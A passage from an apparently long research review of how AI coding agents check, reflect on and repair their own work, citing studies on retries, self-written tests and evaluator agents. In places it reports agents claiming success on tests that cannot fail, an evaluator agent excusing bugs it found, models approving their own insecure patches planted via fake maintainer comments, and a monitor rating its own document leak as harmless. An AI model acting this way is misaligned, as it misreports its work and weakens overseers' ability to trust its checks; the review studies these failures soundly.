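| 10 | 110 of 119 | 117 of 119 | 7 |

Reflection mainly reduced the number of retries. Fresh attempts eventually turned nearly as many failures into working programs, but they took 281 retries, compared with 176 for reflection. Reflection also used few extra tokens here. Average tokens per problem rose by 1% to 28% for the models that retried and had comparable counts, although those averages include the shared first attempts.

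The benefit depended on what the feedback contained. When the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next reflective attempt passed all three checks in 41 of 44 cases, compared with 38 of 101 for fresh attempts after the same kind of rejection. When a program's result wasn't good enough, the feedback was only that the result had to improve, and the next reflective attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

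In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut stock material into the ordered widths using as few stock pieces as possible. It found a solution that used 87 pieces and correctly called it optimal. But its program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated, so it had not ruled out a better solution that used other patterns. The judge explained this, and on the next attempt the model checked its solution against a lower bound that covers every possible pattern before again reporting 87 pieces.

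Without reflection, the model made the same unproven claim in all ten attempts, although its instructions ended with a warning against it. Simply retrying works when failures are partly random but is of little use when the model misunderstands the task in the same way each time.

This kind of mistake accounts for much of the headline result. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the 27 extra problems that reflection rescued after one retry. If the researchers had accepted unproven claims of optimality whenever the solution was otherwise good enough, reflection's lead would have been eight problems after one retry and five after ten attempts. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly poor results without a named cause, did slightly worse with reflection than without it over the first three attempts.

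The experiment also can't show how much the written reflection added. The reflective retry had the old program and the model's advice, which drew on the judge's explanation, while the fresh attempt had none of these. Passing on the explanation alone might have worked just as well. In *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), three models with no separate reflection step completed tasks through a service that enforced unusual rules. They averaged 4.0 to 4.6 retries, out of a maximum of five, with ordinary error messages and 1.3 to 2.0 with messages that suggested the fix.

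Advice can also help before an agent has failed. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that small models writing robot programs did about as well when given fixed guidance from the first attempt onward as when given feedback after failing, and they used fewer tokens per success with the fixed guidance. A reflection that contains only general advice might belong in the original instructions.

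### Why locating the error saves attempts

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) explains mathematically how naming a defect can save attempts. It treats a solution as a series of steps. If there are 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, about one in 87 independent attempts succeeds. With 40 steps, about one in 7,500 does. The number of plain retries needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task.

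A reflection that identifies the first wrong step in a failed attempt rules out every attempt that continues from that step, whereas rejecting the attempt as a whole rules out only that sequence of steps. For example, an agent that learns it is in the wrong house doesn't need to search each room.

The result rests on four assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model has at least a small chance γ of choosing a correct next step.
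- Once the same first error has appeared in m failed attempts, each further reflection on it has at least a chance q of naming it. Otherwise the reflection names a later wrong step.
- Each time a reflection names a step, the model becomes less likely to choose it by a factor of e^η relative to the alternatives.
- The model may resume from an earlier partial solution, but never from one that contains a step it has already named as wrong.

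The model must also know when an attempt has failed, so the theory takes a reliable verdict for granted. Under these conditions, for a task with n steps and at most W options at each, the model finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ within

$$T = \tilde{O}\left(nWm + \frac{nW}{q\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{q^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

attempts. The symbol Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors, so the formula describes how the number grows and doesn't predict it for a particular task. If the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the number of attempts, whereas in the example above it multiplied the plain retries by 87.

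The advantage disappears if the agent's reflections identify errors too late. Suppose the agent blames only steps in the second half of an n-step solution until it has ruled all of those out, and every wrong path in the first half keeps branching. Wolf and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct first step then stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or about 1,000 for a 20-step task and about a million for a 40-step one. Occasionally blaming a correct step is less harmful, since the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of false alarms.

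Real agents only partly meet these conditions. GPT-4 found the first wrong step about half the time in Tyen and colleagues' tests. Agents doing household tasks sometimes blamed the wrong cause repeatedly. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models return to steps they have already rejected, and that this loop explains many of their failures. Anchoring also breaks the third assumption, because an agent can become more likely, instead of less, to repeat a failed step that stays in its context.

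The theory fits the optimization study well, though that study didn't test it. The judge's explanations identified the faulty part of the program, which "improve the result" did not. The theory may also help explain why test output added so little in Verma's experiment. A wrong output value shows that something failed, but the model still has to work out where the error began.

### Small models and frontier models

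The strongest evidence against reflection comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current frontier models. Verma's own results suggest that anchoring matters less as models improve. Across six configurations from two model families, just seeing the failed program lowered the score by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of problems at first, and by 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A better model's failed program is presumably closer to correct, so it is a better starting point. Six configurations are too few to tell at what level of ability the penalty disappears, but there is little reason to expect a frontier model to lose 6 points this way on short Python functions.

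The missing verdict problem seems to carry over. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The agent either made the attempts independently or started each new attempt with a summary of the previous one.

| Feedback | Single attempt | Five independent attempts | Five successive attempts |
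|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 68.2% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Official tests | 67.6% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Without tests, all three models solved more tasks with independent attempts than with successive ones, where the model learns from its previous attempt. The model picked the best of its independent attempts, while the successive method always submitted its last. With the official tests, a task counted as solved if any attempt solved it, and all three models did better with successive attempts. The models therefore gained more from their failures when they had a reliable signal that they had failed. The gaps average only three to five tasks, and the comparison equalizes the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

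When total tokens are equal, independent attempts may also be a weaker baseline for newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total token budget. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were less likely to solve a problem in any of ten short attempts than in one long one, presumably because each short attempt ran out of tokens before making much progress.

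That doesn't establish that a written reflection is the best use of the remaining budget. In *PAUSE* (2026), coding agents resumed failed repairs from just before their first edit. With a new plan from the agent's own model, they recovered 12 failures (5.4%), about as many as they did by simply carrying on.

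## How far command-line agents can trust their own checks

Retrying helps most when an agent has a reliable sign that it failed. A command-line agent, which works by typing commands into a terminal, can gather some evidence by compiling its program, running it on an example, or opening the file it has just written. But the agent itself chooses which commands to run and decides when the results are good enough to stop.

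Luo and colleagues measured how well self-checking works for ten language models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. All ten used the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a terminal and doesn't tell it to check its work. Each model attempted every task three times.

### Grading the first complete solution

Judging whether an agent's check was right requires knowing whether the work was correct at the time of the check. A benchmark normally grades only the end of a trial, and by then the agent may have fixed a fault or introduced a new one. Luo and colleagues therefore graded the agent's first complete solution, the earliest one it could have submitted. They started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to that point, and ran the official grader. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's first round of checks, which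 ends when the agent starts to change its solution in response.

In the run with the Coq proof, for example, the agent wrote a full proof, and the official grader rejected the replayed version. The agent then compiled the proof and got an error message, which the study counts as a detected error. The agent replaced the faulty step and compiled again. The final proof passed the official grader, so the study also counts a successful repair.

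Three language models read the records without seeing the final grade and marked where the first complete solution appeared and what the first checks showed. All three agreed on the first solution in 74% of records and on the checking in 85%, and a majority vote settled all but 4%. The researchers also corrected the labels of 20 records by hand, and the three models scored between 77% and 87% against them. Those scores fit shares of 60 labels, three per record, but not shares of 20 records. If so, the models got a whole record right less often than the scores suggest. With this much error in the labels, a gap of a few points between two agents is weak evidence of a real difference.

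### From 100 wrong solutions to about 30 repairs

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, but this includes checks as weak as listing a folder to see whether a file exists. The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Error signals correct | Passes correct | Detected errors repaired | Final accuracy |
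|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 99% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 93% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 89% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 87% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 85% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 93% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Of 100 wrong first solutions, the agents' checks expose about 61, and the agents repair about 30 of those. The figure of 30 comes from multiplying averages across models, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. Multiplying the rates for each model separately gives an average of 29 repairs, with a range from 17 for Qwen3.5-9B to 41 for Opus 4.8.

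A miss rate of 39% is somewhat lower than the 50% for GPT-4's own tests on MBPP in 2023, though the tasks are too different for a real comparison. Surprisingly, the stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong solutions, while the far weaker Qwen3.5-9B missed 30%. A likely reason is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are harder to see. A crash makes an error obvious, and a strong model's first version probably crashes less often.

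The strong models did much better at repair. GPT-5.5 fixed three quarters of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed only a quarter. Across the ten models, the correlation between repair rate and final accuracy was 0.98. Some of this correlation is expected because every repair directly raises final accuracy.

"Detected" errors here include ones the agent didn't notice, because the labelling instructions count an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicts the task. The 61% therefore measures what appeared on the screen, and agents may have overlooked some of the errors they failed to repair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found something similar in coding agents. In at least 43 of 300 misses, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

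### Why an error is stronger evidence than a pass

When an agent's own checks exposed an error, its solution was wrong 93% of the time. When they found nothing, the solution was right only 52% of the time, so passing the checks was little assurance that the work was correct.

Part of the reason is that one bad result shows a program is wrong, unless the check itself is faulty, whereas a pass covers only the cases the agent tried. The agents' checks raised an error on 61% of wrong solutions and at most 10% of right ones, so an error multiplied the odds that the solution was wrong by about six. By the acceptance formula, a pass multiplied the odds that it was right by only 2.3.

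The rest of the gap comes from how often the agents' first solutions were wrong. On average, 68% were, so a check that always reported an error would have been right 68% of the time. With the stronger agent from the earlier example, which was right 80% of the time, 90% of passes were correct but only about 60% of error signals were. Error signals therefore deserve more trust than passes only on hard tasks. Among these ten agents, the gap was already much narrower for the better ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, 99% of error signals and 30% of passes were correct, compared with 85% and 67% for Opus 4.8.

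### How much the later work improved the result

Despite their misses, the agents raised their average accuracy from 32% to 57% after the first complete solution. The smallest gain for any model was almost 15 points.

Going by the rates for each model, about 18 or 19 of the 25 points come from repairing errors that the first round of checks exposed. Most of the rest presumably come from solutions that passed the first round but that the agent improved later anyway. The figure of 30 repairs per 100 wrong solutions therefore slightly understates how often the agents fix their mistakes. The overall gain is about 37 per 100 wrong solutions, after subtracting any correct solutions that the agents spoiled. This figure is rough because final accuracy covers every task, while initial accuracy covers only the solutions that the researchers could replay.

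At least some of the gain, and perhaps much of it, is ordinary debugging rather than self-correction in any deep sense. The first complete solution is often a draft that the agent hasn't run yet, like the Coq proof, and few programmers would expect such a draft to work. The study also has no group of agents that kept working without running checks, so it can't separate the value of the checks from that of more time.

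Luo and colleagues acknowledge that another harness might encourage more or better checks. Models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have also come out, and a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent includes some of them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop software features in two to ten stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

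The agents passed 63% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. They passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 23% of the time when it had failed. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' tests rarely went back to earlier stages, so an error that got past the first check usually stayed in the code while the agent built on it. The 95% figure is not comparable with the 39% from TerminalBench, because it covers only errors that had already survived whatever checks the agent ran when it wrote the code.

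### What agents put in their tests

Many of the tests that agents write for themselves can't fail. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. In the agents' test files, they distinguished assertions, which stop with an error if a condition is false, from print statements, which only display a value that the agent has to read and judge.

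Print statements outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to compare. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Printed values can help show what a program does, and GPT-4o gained slightly from such information in the earlier self-debugging experiments. But when they are used as a final check, the model that wrote the program must judge whether they are correct. More than half of the assertions checked for one exact value, which the model also had to work out itself.

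Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more problems. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them on 97.6%. Since the models differ in many other ways, Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling two models to write new test files and two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model switched as told | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Change in text read |
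|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93% | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 37% | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68% | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 75% | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gained 27 problems and lost 27 others, so its total stayed the same. The two models that stopped writing tests solved 22 fewer problems between them, out of 1,000 attempts. That could also be chance, but a small real loss is possible. The experiment suggests that an extra file of self-written tests adds little to the other checks an agent can make, and uses a considerable number of tokens. It doesn't show that checking is useless, because the models could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly.

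### How self-written tests miss faults

Agents sometimes write tests that are too loose to catch serious errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Luna had to calculate how a solid object moves under a load. The agent's test allowed an error larger than the movement itself, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. The program passed the agent's tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. In another task, the agent rewrote its tests without changing the program. The program passed the new tests but failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

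Test results can also go out of date. In 6% of the failed submissions in the same study, the agent changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without retesting it.

A misunderstanding is harder to catch when the program and its tests share it. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote and tested verifiers, which are programs that check other agents' work. Some verifiers contained rules that the task didn't justify. For eight of 16 flawed verifiers, the model tested only solutions that its unjustified rule already allowed, which *VerifierBench* calls "confirmatory self-testing". In a task about Django, a framework for building websites, the model tried its verifier on a fix in one permitted file and spent several rounds repairing the test setup until everything worked as intended. It never tried a fix in the kind of file that would have exposed the restriction, and more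 tests of the same sort would all have passed.

An agent's tests can miss a fault even when the agent has understood the requirement. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a coding agent wrote a document service in which the keys that mark repeated requests and the cursors that mark a position in a list of results had to be tied to a user. The agent implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys and cursors to a session instead, the program still passed all of the agent's tests, although a separate verifier detected the problem. This gap does little harm while the agent's code is correct, but the same tests would miss a later mistake of this kind.

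*SWE-Mutation* (2026), by Sun and colleagues, uses planted faults on a larger scale, with 2,636 faulty versions of programs across 800 tasks. Luo and colleagues cite it as evidence that current models struggle to write tests that distinguish correct programs from realistically faulty ones.

Passing the project's existing tests doesn't guarantee success either. *Built on Broken Assumptions* counted 184 misses in which the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of them, that run used the project's own test suite. People write such tests for existing features, so they may not cover behaviour the agent has just added.

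### When the tests reject correct work

Newer models write tests that catch most wrong programs, but these tests also reject many correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 attempted repairs for 619 software problems, which the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. Twelve coding agents wrote their own tests for each problem, and the researchers ran those tests on all the repairs.

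| Model | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 76% |

GPT-5.6-sol's results here reverse its pattern from TerminalBench. Assuming nearly all of its test runs gave a usable result, a pass raised the odds that a repair was correct more than fourfold, while a failure raised the odds that it was wrong less than twofold. An agent that treated every failure of such tests as a real error would rewrite a lot of correct code, as GPT-4 probably did on MBPP.

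The difference probably comes from whose solutions the tests checked. On TerminalBench, each agent checked its own solution, and an agent rarely writes a test that contradicts a choice it has just made. In *SWEPatchTest*, the tests had to check repairs from many agents, which solved the same problem in different ways. A test that requires an incidental detail of one solution will reject the others. Lu and colleagues also left out problems that most agents found easy to reproduce, so the figures cover difficult cases.

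Some of the disagreements aren't clearly the agent's fault, because a vague task description can leave room for different reasonable tests. In one problem, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked, so it accepted a repair that the official tests rejected. It also required an error message for an empty list, which the official tests didn't, so it rejected a correct repair. The problem description mentioned neither the order nor the error message.

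A perfect set of tests would fail on the original faulty program, reject every wrong repair and accept every correct one. GPT-5.6-sol wrote such a set for 9% of the problems, the highest share of any agent. The standard is demanding because the average problem came with 133 repairs and a single wrong verdict counts as failure. In practice, an agent's tests only need to work on the few versions it writes itself.

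### Training agents to check and repair

If a model checks its work poorly, one could train it on examples of good checking. The obvious way is to have this student model imitate complete sessions from a stronger teacher model. Luo and colleagues point out that the teacher in these sessions checks its own solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's, so the student never sees how to deal with the kind of mistake it makes.

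They therefore let the student work until it had a complete solution, then handed the session to the teacher, GLM-5.2. They gave the teacher the same history and files and instructed it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The instructions address several of the faults described above. The teacher must not take the expected result from the program under test, must count only evidence gathered after the last change, and must consider that a failed check may itself be wrong.

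The researchers kept only sessions whose final result passed the official grader. They removed the special instructions and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part of each session. Training relies on the grader to check results, but the trained student works without it.

The table compares this method with imitating complete teacher sessions, using the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each student. SWE-bench Verified tests the students on a different kind of work, since they trained only on terminal tasks.

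| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Complete teacher sessions | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
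| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Students trained with the takeover method gained 10 to 17 points on the terminal tasks, 4 to 9 points more than students trained on complete sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, training on complete sessions lowered scores sharply, by 26 points for the smallest student. The takeover method lowered that student's score by 2 points and slightly raised the scores of the other two.

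Another experiment varied which model began the session. The smallest student reached 33.3% when it learned from sessions in which the teacher took over from the student's own solution, and 29.2% when the teacher had also written the first solution. Its scores fell in between when the first solutions came from the two larger students. The theory predicts this order, but the scores varied by 1 to 5 points between runs, so the evidence is modest.

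Better checking and repair explain only part of the improvement. Of the average gain of about 13 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions, even though the training covered only what happened after them. The students may have learned how to solve the tasks from the teacher's repairs, which are themselves examples of correct work. The other 7 points came from the later stage, where students turned more wrong solutions into right ones and spoiled fewer than 2%. The published breakdown doesn't separate noticing more errors from repairing them better. The experiment also didn't test how untrained students would do with the teacher's checking instructions in their prompt, a remedy that would require no training.

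On tasks that all versions could solve, the trained students took 12% to 36% fewer turns. They wrote about three to four times as much text, but total token use stayed the same or fell because fewer turns meant rereading the session less often.

Lu and colleagues trained a model to write tests instead. They started with a Qwen3 model already trained on examples of software repair and added examples of agents writing tests, chosen for how well the tests separated correct repairs from wrong ones. The share of problems the model solved rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.1% to 63.3% on a multilingual version. Adding the examples seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen. With the same amount of data, this selection standard improved repair by less than one point over a looser one, which required only that tests fail on the faulty program and pass on the official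 repair. Because the baseline model had no extra training data, some of the gain may also come from training longer.

Other projects train agents to recover from visible failures. *ReTerm* (2026) collects a terminal agent's own failed runs and trains the agent to recover from them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train agents on written reflections. They built 557 simulated services whose tools fail at random, in ways copied from 24,510 real error messages. A model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote short rules for recovery.

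The student then returned to the point just before its first mistake and continued with the relevant rule in view. If it succeeded, the researchers deleted the rule and trained the student on the rest of the session, so that it would learn to recover without being told how. They also trained it on restarts from the beginning and on corrections from simulated users. They finished with reinforcement learning in which some tools kept failing. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed earlier methods of its size on five tool-use benchmarks. In effect, this moves the reflection from the agent's memory into its weights, after an external check has confirmed that the advice led to success.

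Much of *Agent-Reflex*'s training concerns failures with a visible signal, such as a timeout, an error message or a complaint from the user. An agent that learns to respond well to these signals should repair more of the errors it detects. It may improve less on the 39% of wrong solutions that passed the agents' own checks on TerminalBench, because those produced no such signal.

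## Models that approve their own flawed work

Review can fail even when a model finds an error, because the model may then dismiss it as unimportant. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by its engineer Rajasekaran of a system that builds whole web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. In early runs, the system's separate tester found real bugs, judged them to be minor, and approved the work anyway.

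### A tester that excused the bugs it found

The system has three agents, all running Claude. A planner expands the prompt into a full product specification, and a generator writes the code. In the first version, the generator wrote one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running application in a web browser, as a user would, and checks the database behind it.

Before writing any code for a feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. In a project to build a retro video game maker, the agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator scored the finished feature on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the generator got a detailed account of the faults and had to try again.

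Rajasekaran used separate agents to do the work and grade it because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. This helped, but the evaluator was still lenient, and the thresholds couldn't correct for that because they applied to scores the evaluator chose. Its testing was also shallow, so it often missed subtler bugs.

To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for disagreements with its verdicts, and rewrote its prompt to address them. This took several rounds but was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

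A single agent given the same video-game prompt produced a game in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable one, though Rajasekaran got stuck at a wall too high to jump. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner and a much longer specification, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

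This is an engineer's account and gives no error rates. The rate at which the tuned evaluator rejected good work would be especially useful, because a prompt that encourages suspicion can also cause harm. When Huang and colleagues told models to find problems with their answers, the models abandoned many correct ones.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator mattered less. Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into single features and moved the testing to the end. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the generator could now do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. During a four-hour, $124 build of a music production program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found a record button that switched on but didn't capture any sound.

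It isn't obvious why the early evaluator excused the bugs it had found. Another copy of Claude, not the evaluator, had written the application. A tendency to stand by its own earlier statements would, if anything, have made the evaluator defend its bug reports. Rajasekaran's explanation is that language models are generous towards the output of language models in general. To test such explanations, researchers need to keep the work the same and change how they present it to the judge.

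### The same patch in a different part of the conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In the code-correctness part, each model wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from. The researchers chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The model then rated each patch on a ten-point scale, and the official tests determined whether the patch was correct.

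The setups differed in where the patch appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the patch in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the patch appeared as the model's last reply, and the user then asked about it. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

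| Where the patch appears | Model's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Model's previous reply | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order when the model rated patches in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated its own patch in the reply that contained it. A higher passing mark would have corrected the problem if the ratings had risen equally for all patches, but they rose mainly for incorrect patches, which brought those ratings closer to the ones for correct patches.

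The large effect on code appeared only when the model had written the patch itself and the conversation also presented it as the model's own reply. The model judged its own patches accurately in a new conversation, and it judged another model's patches accurately even when they appeared as its own reply. A shared blind spot is therefore an unlikely cause, because a model that had misunderstood the problem should have overrated its patch in the new conversation too.

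According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in both columns, but according to the caption of the corresponding chart, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two columns differ in which model judged the code as well as which wrote it. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 within the first column doesn't depend on which account is right. In a comparison of many pairs of models, ratings also increased most where a model judged its own work.

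Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect by itself on how the model rated it. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new conversations and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings under these descriptions typically differed by less than half a point on the ten-point scale.

Telling a model who wrote a text can affect its behavior in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often seven models abandoned an answer after reading a counterargument. Telling a model that the counterargument was its own earlier reasoning raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, though by less than one point for two of the models. This doesn't contradict the result on code, because the experiment tested persuasion and the models became more willing to give up an answer.

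### Approving unsafe actions

The bias also affected judgments of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like notes from a maintainer but asked for something insecure, such as a database query an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model followed the planted request. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

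In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, and reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

These results show that the usual tests can overstate how well a safety monitor judges its own work. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples, most of which another model or a person produced. In the code experiment, such a test would give a score of 0.99 to a monitor that scores 0.89 on its own work. Some bias did appear with fixed examples in the computer-use scenarios, so these tests can sometimes detect it.

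Nobody has established the cause. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave as a coherent agent may distort its judgment of its own recent actions. This is plausible, since in ordinary text a writer who has just presented a solution seldom goes on to condemn it. In their tests, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

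A simple remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse what the model has already computed. The command-line agents in Luo and colleagues' study checked their work in the session that produced it, so this bias may account for some of the 39% of errors they missed. However, those agents could also see the output of real commands, while the models rating patches could not.

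The baseline score of 0.99 seems suspiciously high. It would mean that models can tell good patches from bad almost perfectly just by reading them, yet newer agents have trouble writing tests that do the same. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Self-Attribution Bias* noticed that almost every other model seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much weaker GPT-5 nano, which would be strange if the ratings tracked correctness so closely. The size of the drop may therefore be different for other code. The experiments also used short, simple conversations, and a session of several hours could make the bias stronger or weaker.

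### Judges that are lenient with everyone

A judge can also approve bad work because it can't tell that the work is bad, whoever wrote it. This is easy to mistake for favouritism. Several earlier studies asked models to choose between two answers and found that they often chose their own when the other was better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the judge itself had done badly on these questions, so it may be guessing.

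To separate the two explanations, they took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, keeping the competing answer the same. If the judge favours its own work, it should vote for the substitute less often than it did for its own answer.

On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B was a poor judge but did not favour its own answers, giving its own wrong answers 30% of the vote on average and other models' wrong answers about 36%. The larger Qwen2.5-72B seemed to favour its own answers on a general-knowledge test, giving its own wrong answers 62% and other models' wrong answers 43%, though this result comes from only 50 questions.

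Roytburg and colleagues found that ordinary misjudgment accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. They don't rule out that the rest is real. They mostly tested older open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and current models may differ. But their result agrees with the LessWrong discussion of self-attribution bias, which reports very little leniency towards a model's own patches once the conversation no longer presents them as its own.

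General leniency can be severe. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) asked models to validate feedback written by other models on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The validators accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a miss rate of more than 75%. By the acceptance formula, a pass from such a judge multiplies the odds that the feedback is valid by at most 1.33. If 30% of the feedback were valid initially, at most about 36% of the accepted feedback would be valid.

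A vote among several validators didn't solve this. Letting a minority veto a piece of feedback worked better than following the majority, but every validator was lenient, so there were often too few objections for a veto. *Beyond Consensus* got better results by using a small set of human verdicts to estimate and correct for the validators' bias, which reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%. That estimate is useful for comparing two systems, but an agent in a retry loop needs a verdict on each particular piece of work.

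This leniency may not depend on who produced the work. *Beyond Consensus* left human-written work to future research, and Rajasekaran reports no test of the evaluator on a human programmer's application, so the evaluator might have excused a person's bugs just as readily. The remedy depends on the cause, because moving the work to a new conversation helps against self-attribution bias but does not correct a judge that accepts nearly everything.

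### Revising to please the judge

Even a fairly good judge can become unreliable if an agent keeps revising its work to raise the judge's score. The score reflects both the quality of the work and the judge's errors, such as overrating ornate sentences. A revision can therefore raise the score by improving the work or by adding more of what the judge overrates. The agent tends to fix the obvious faults first. After that, there may be little left to improve, but revisions that exploit the judge's errors can still easily raise the score.

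A simple model shows how much of a higher score to believe. Suppose an agent writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and the judge's errors vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances σ²_Q and σ²_E, then a draft that scores g points above the average is better than average by an expected

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,g$$

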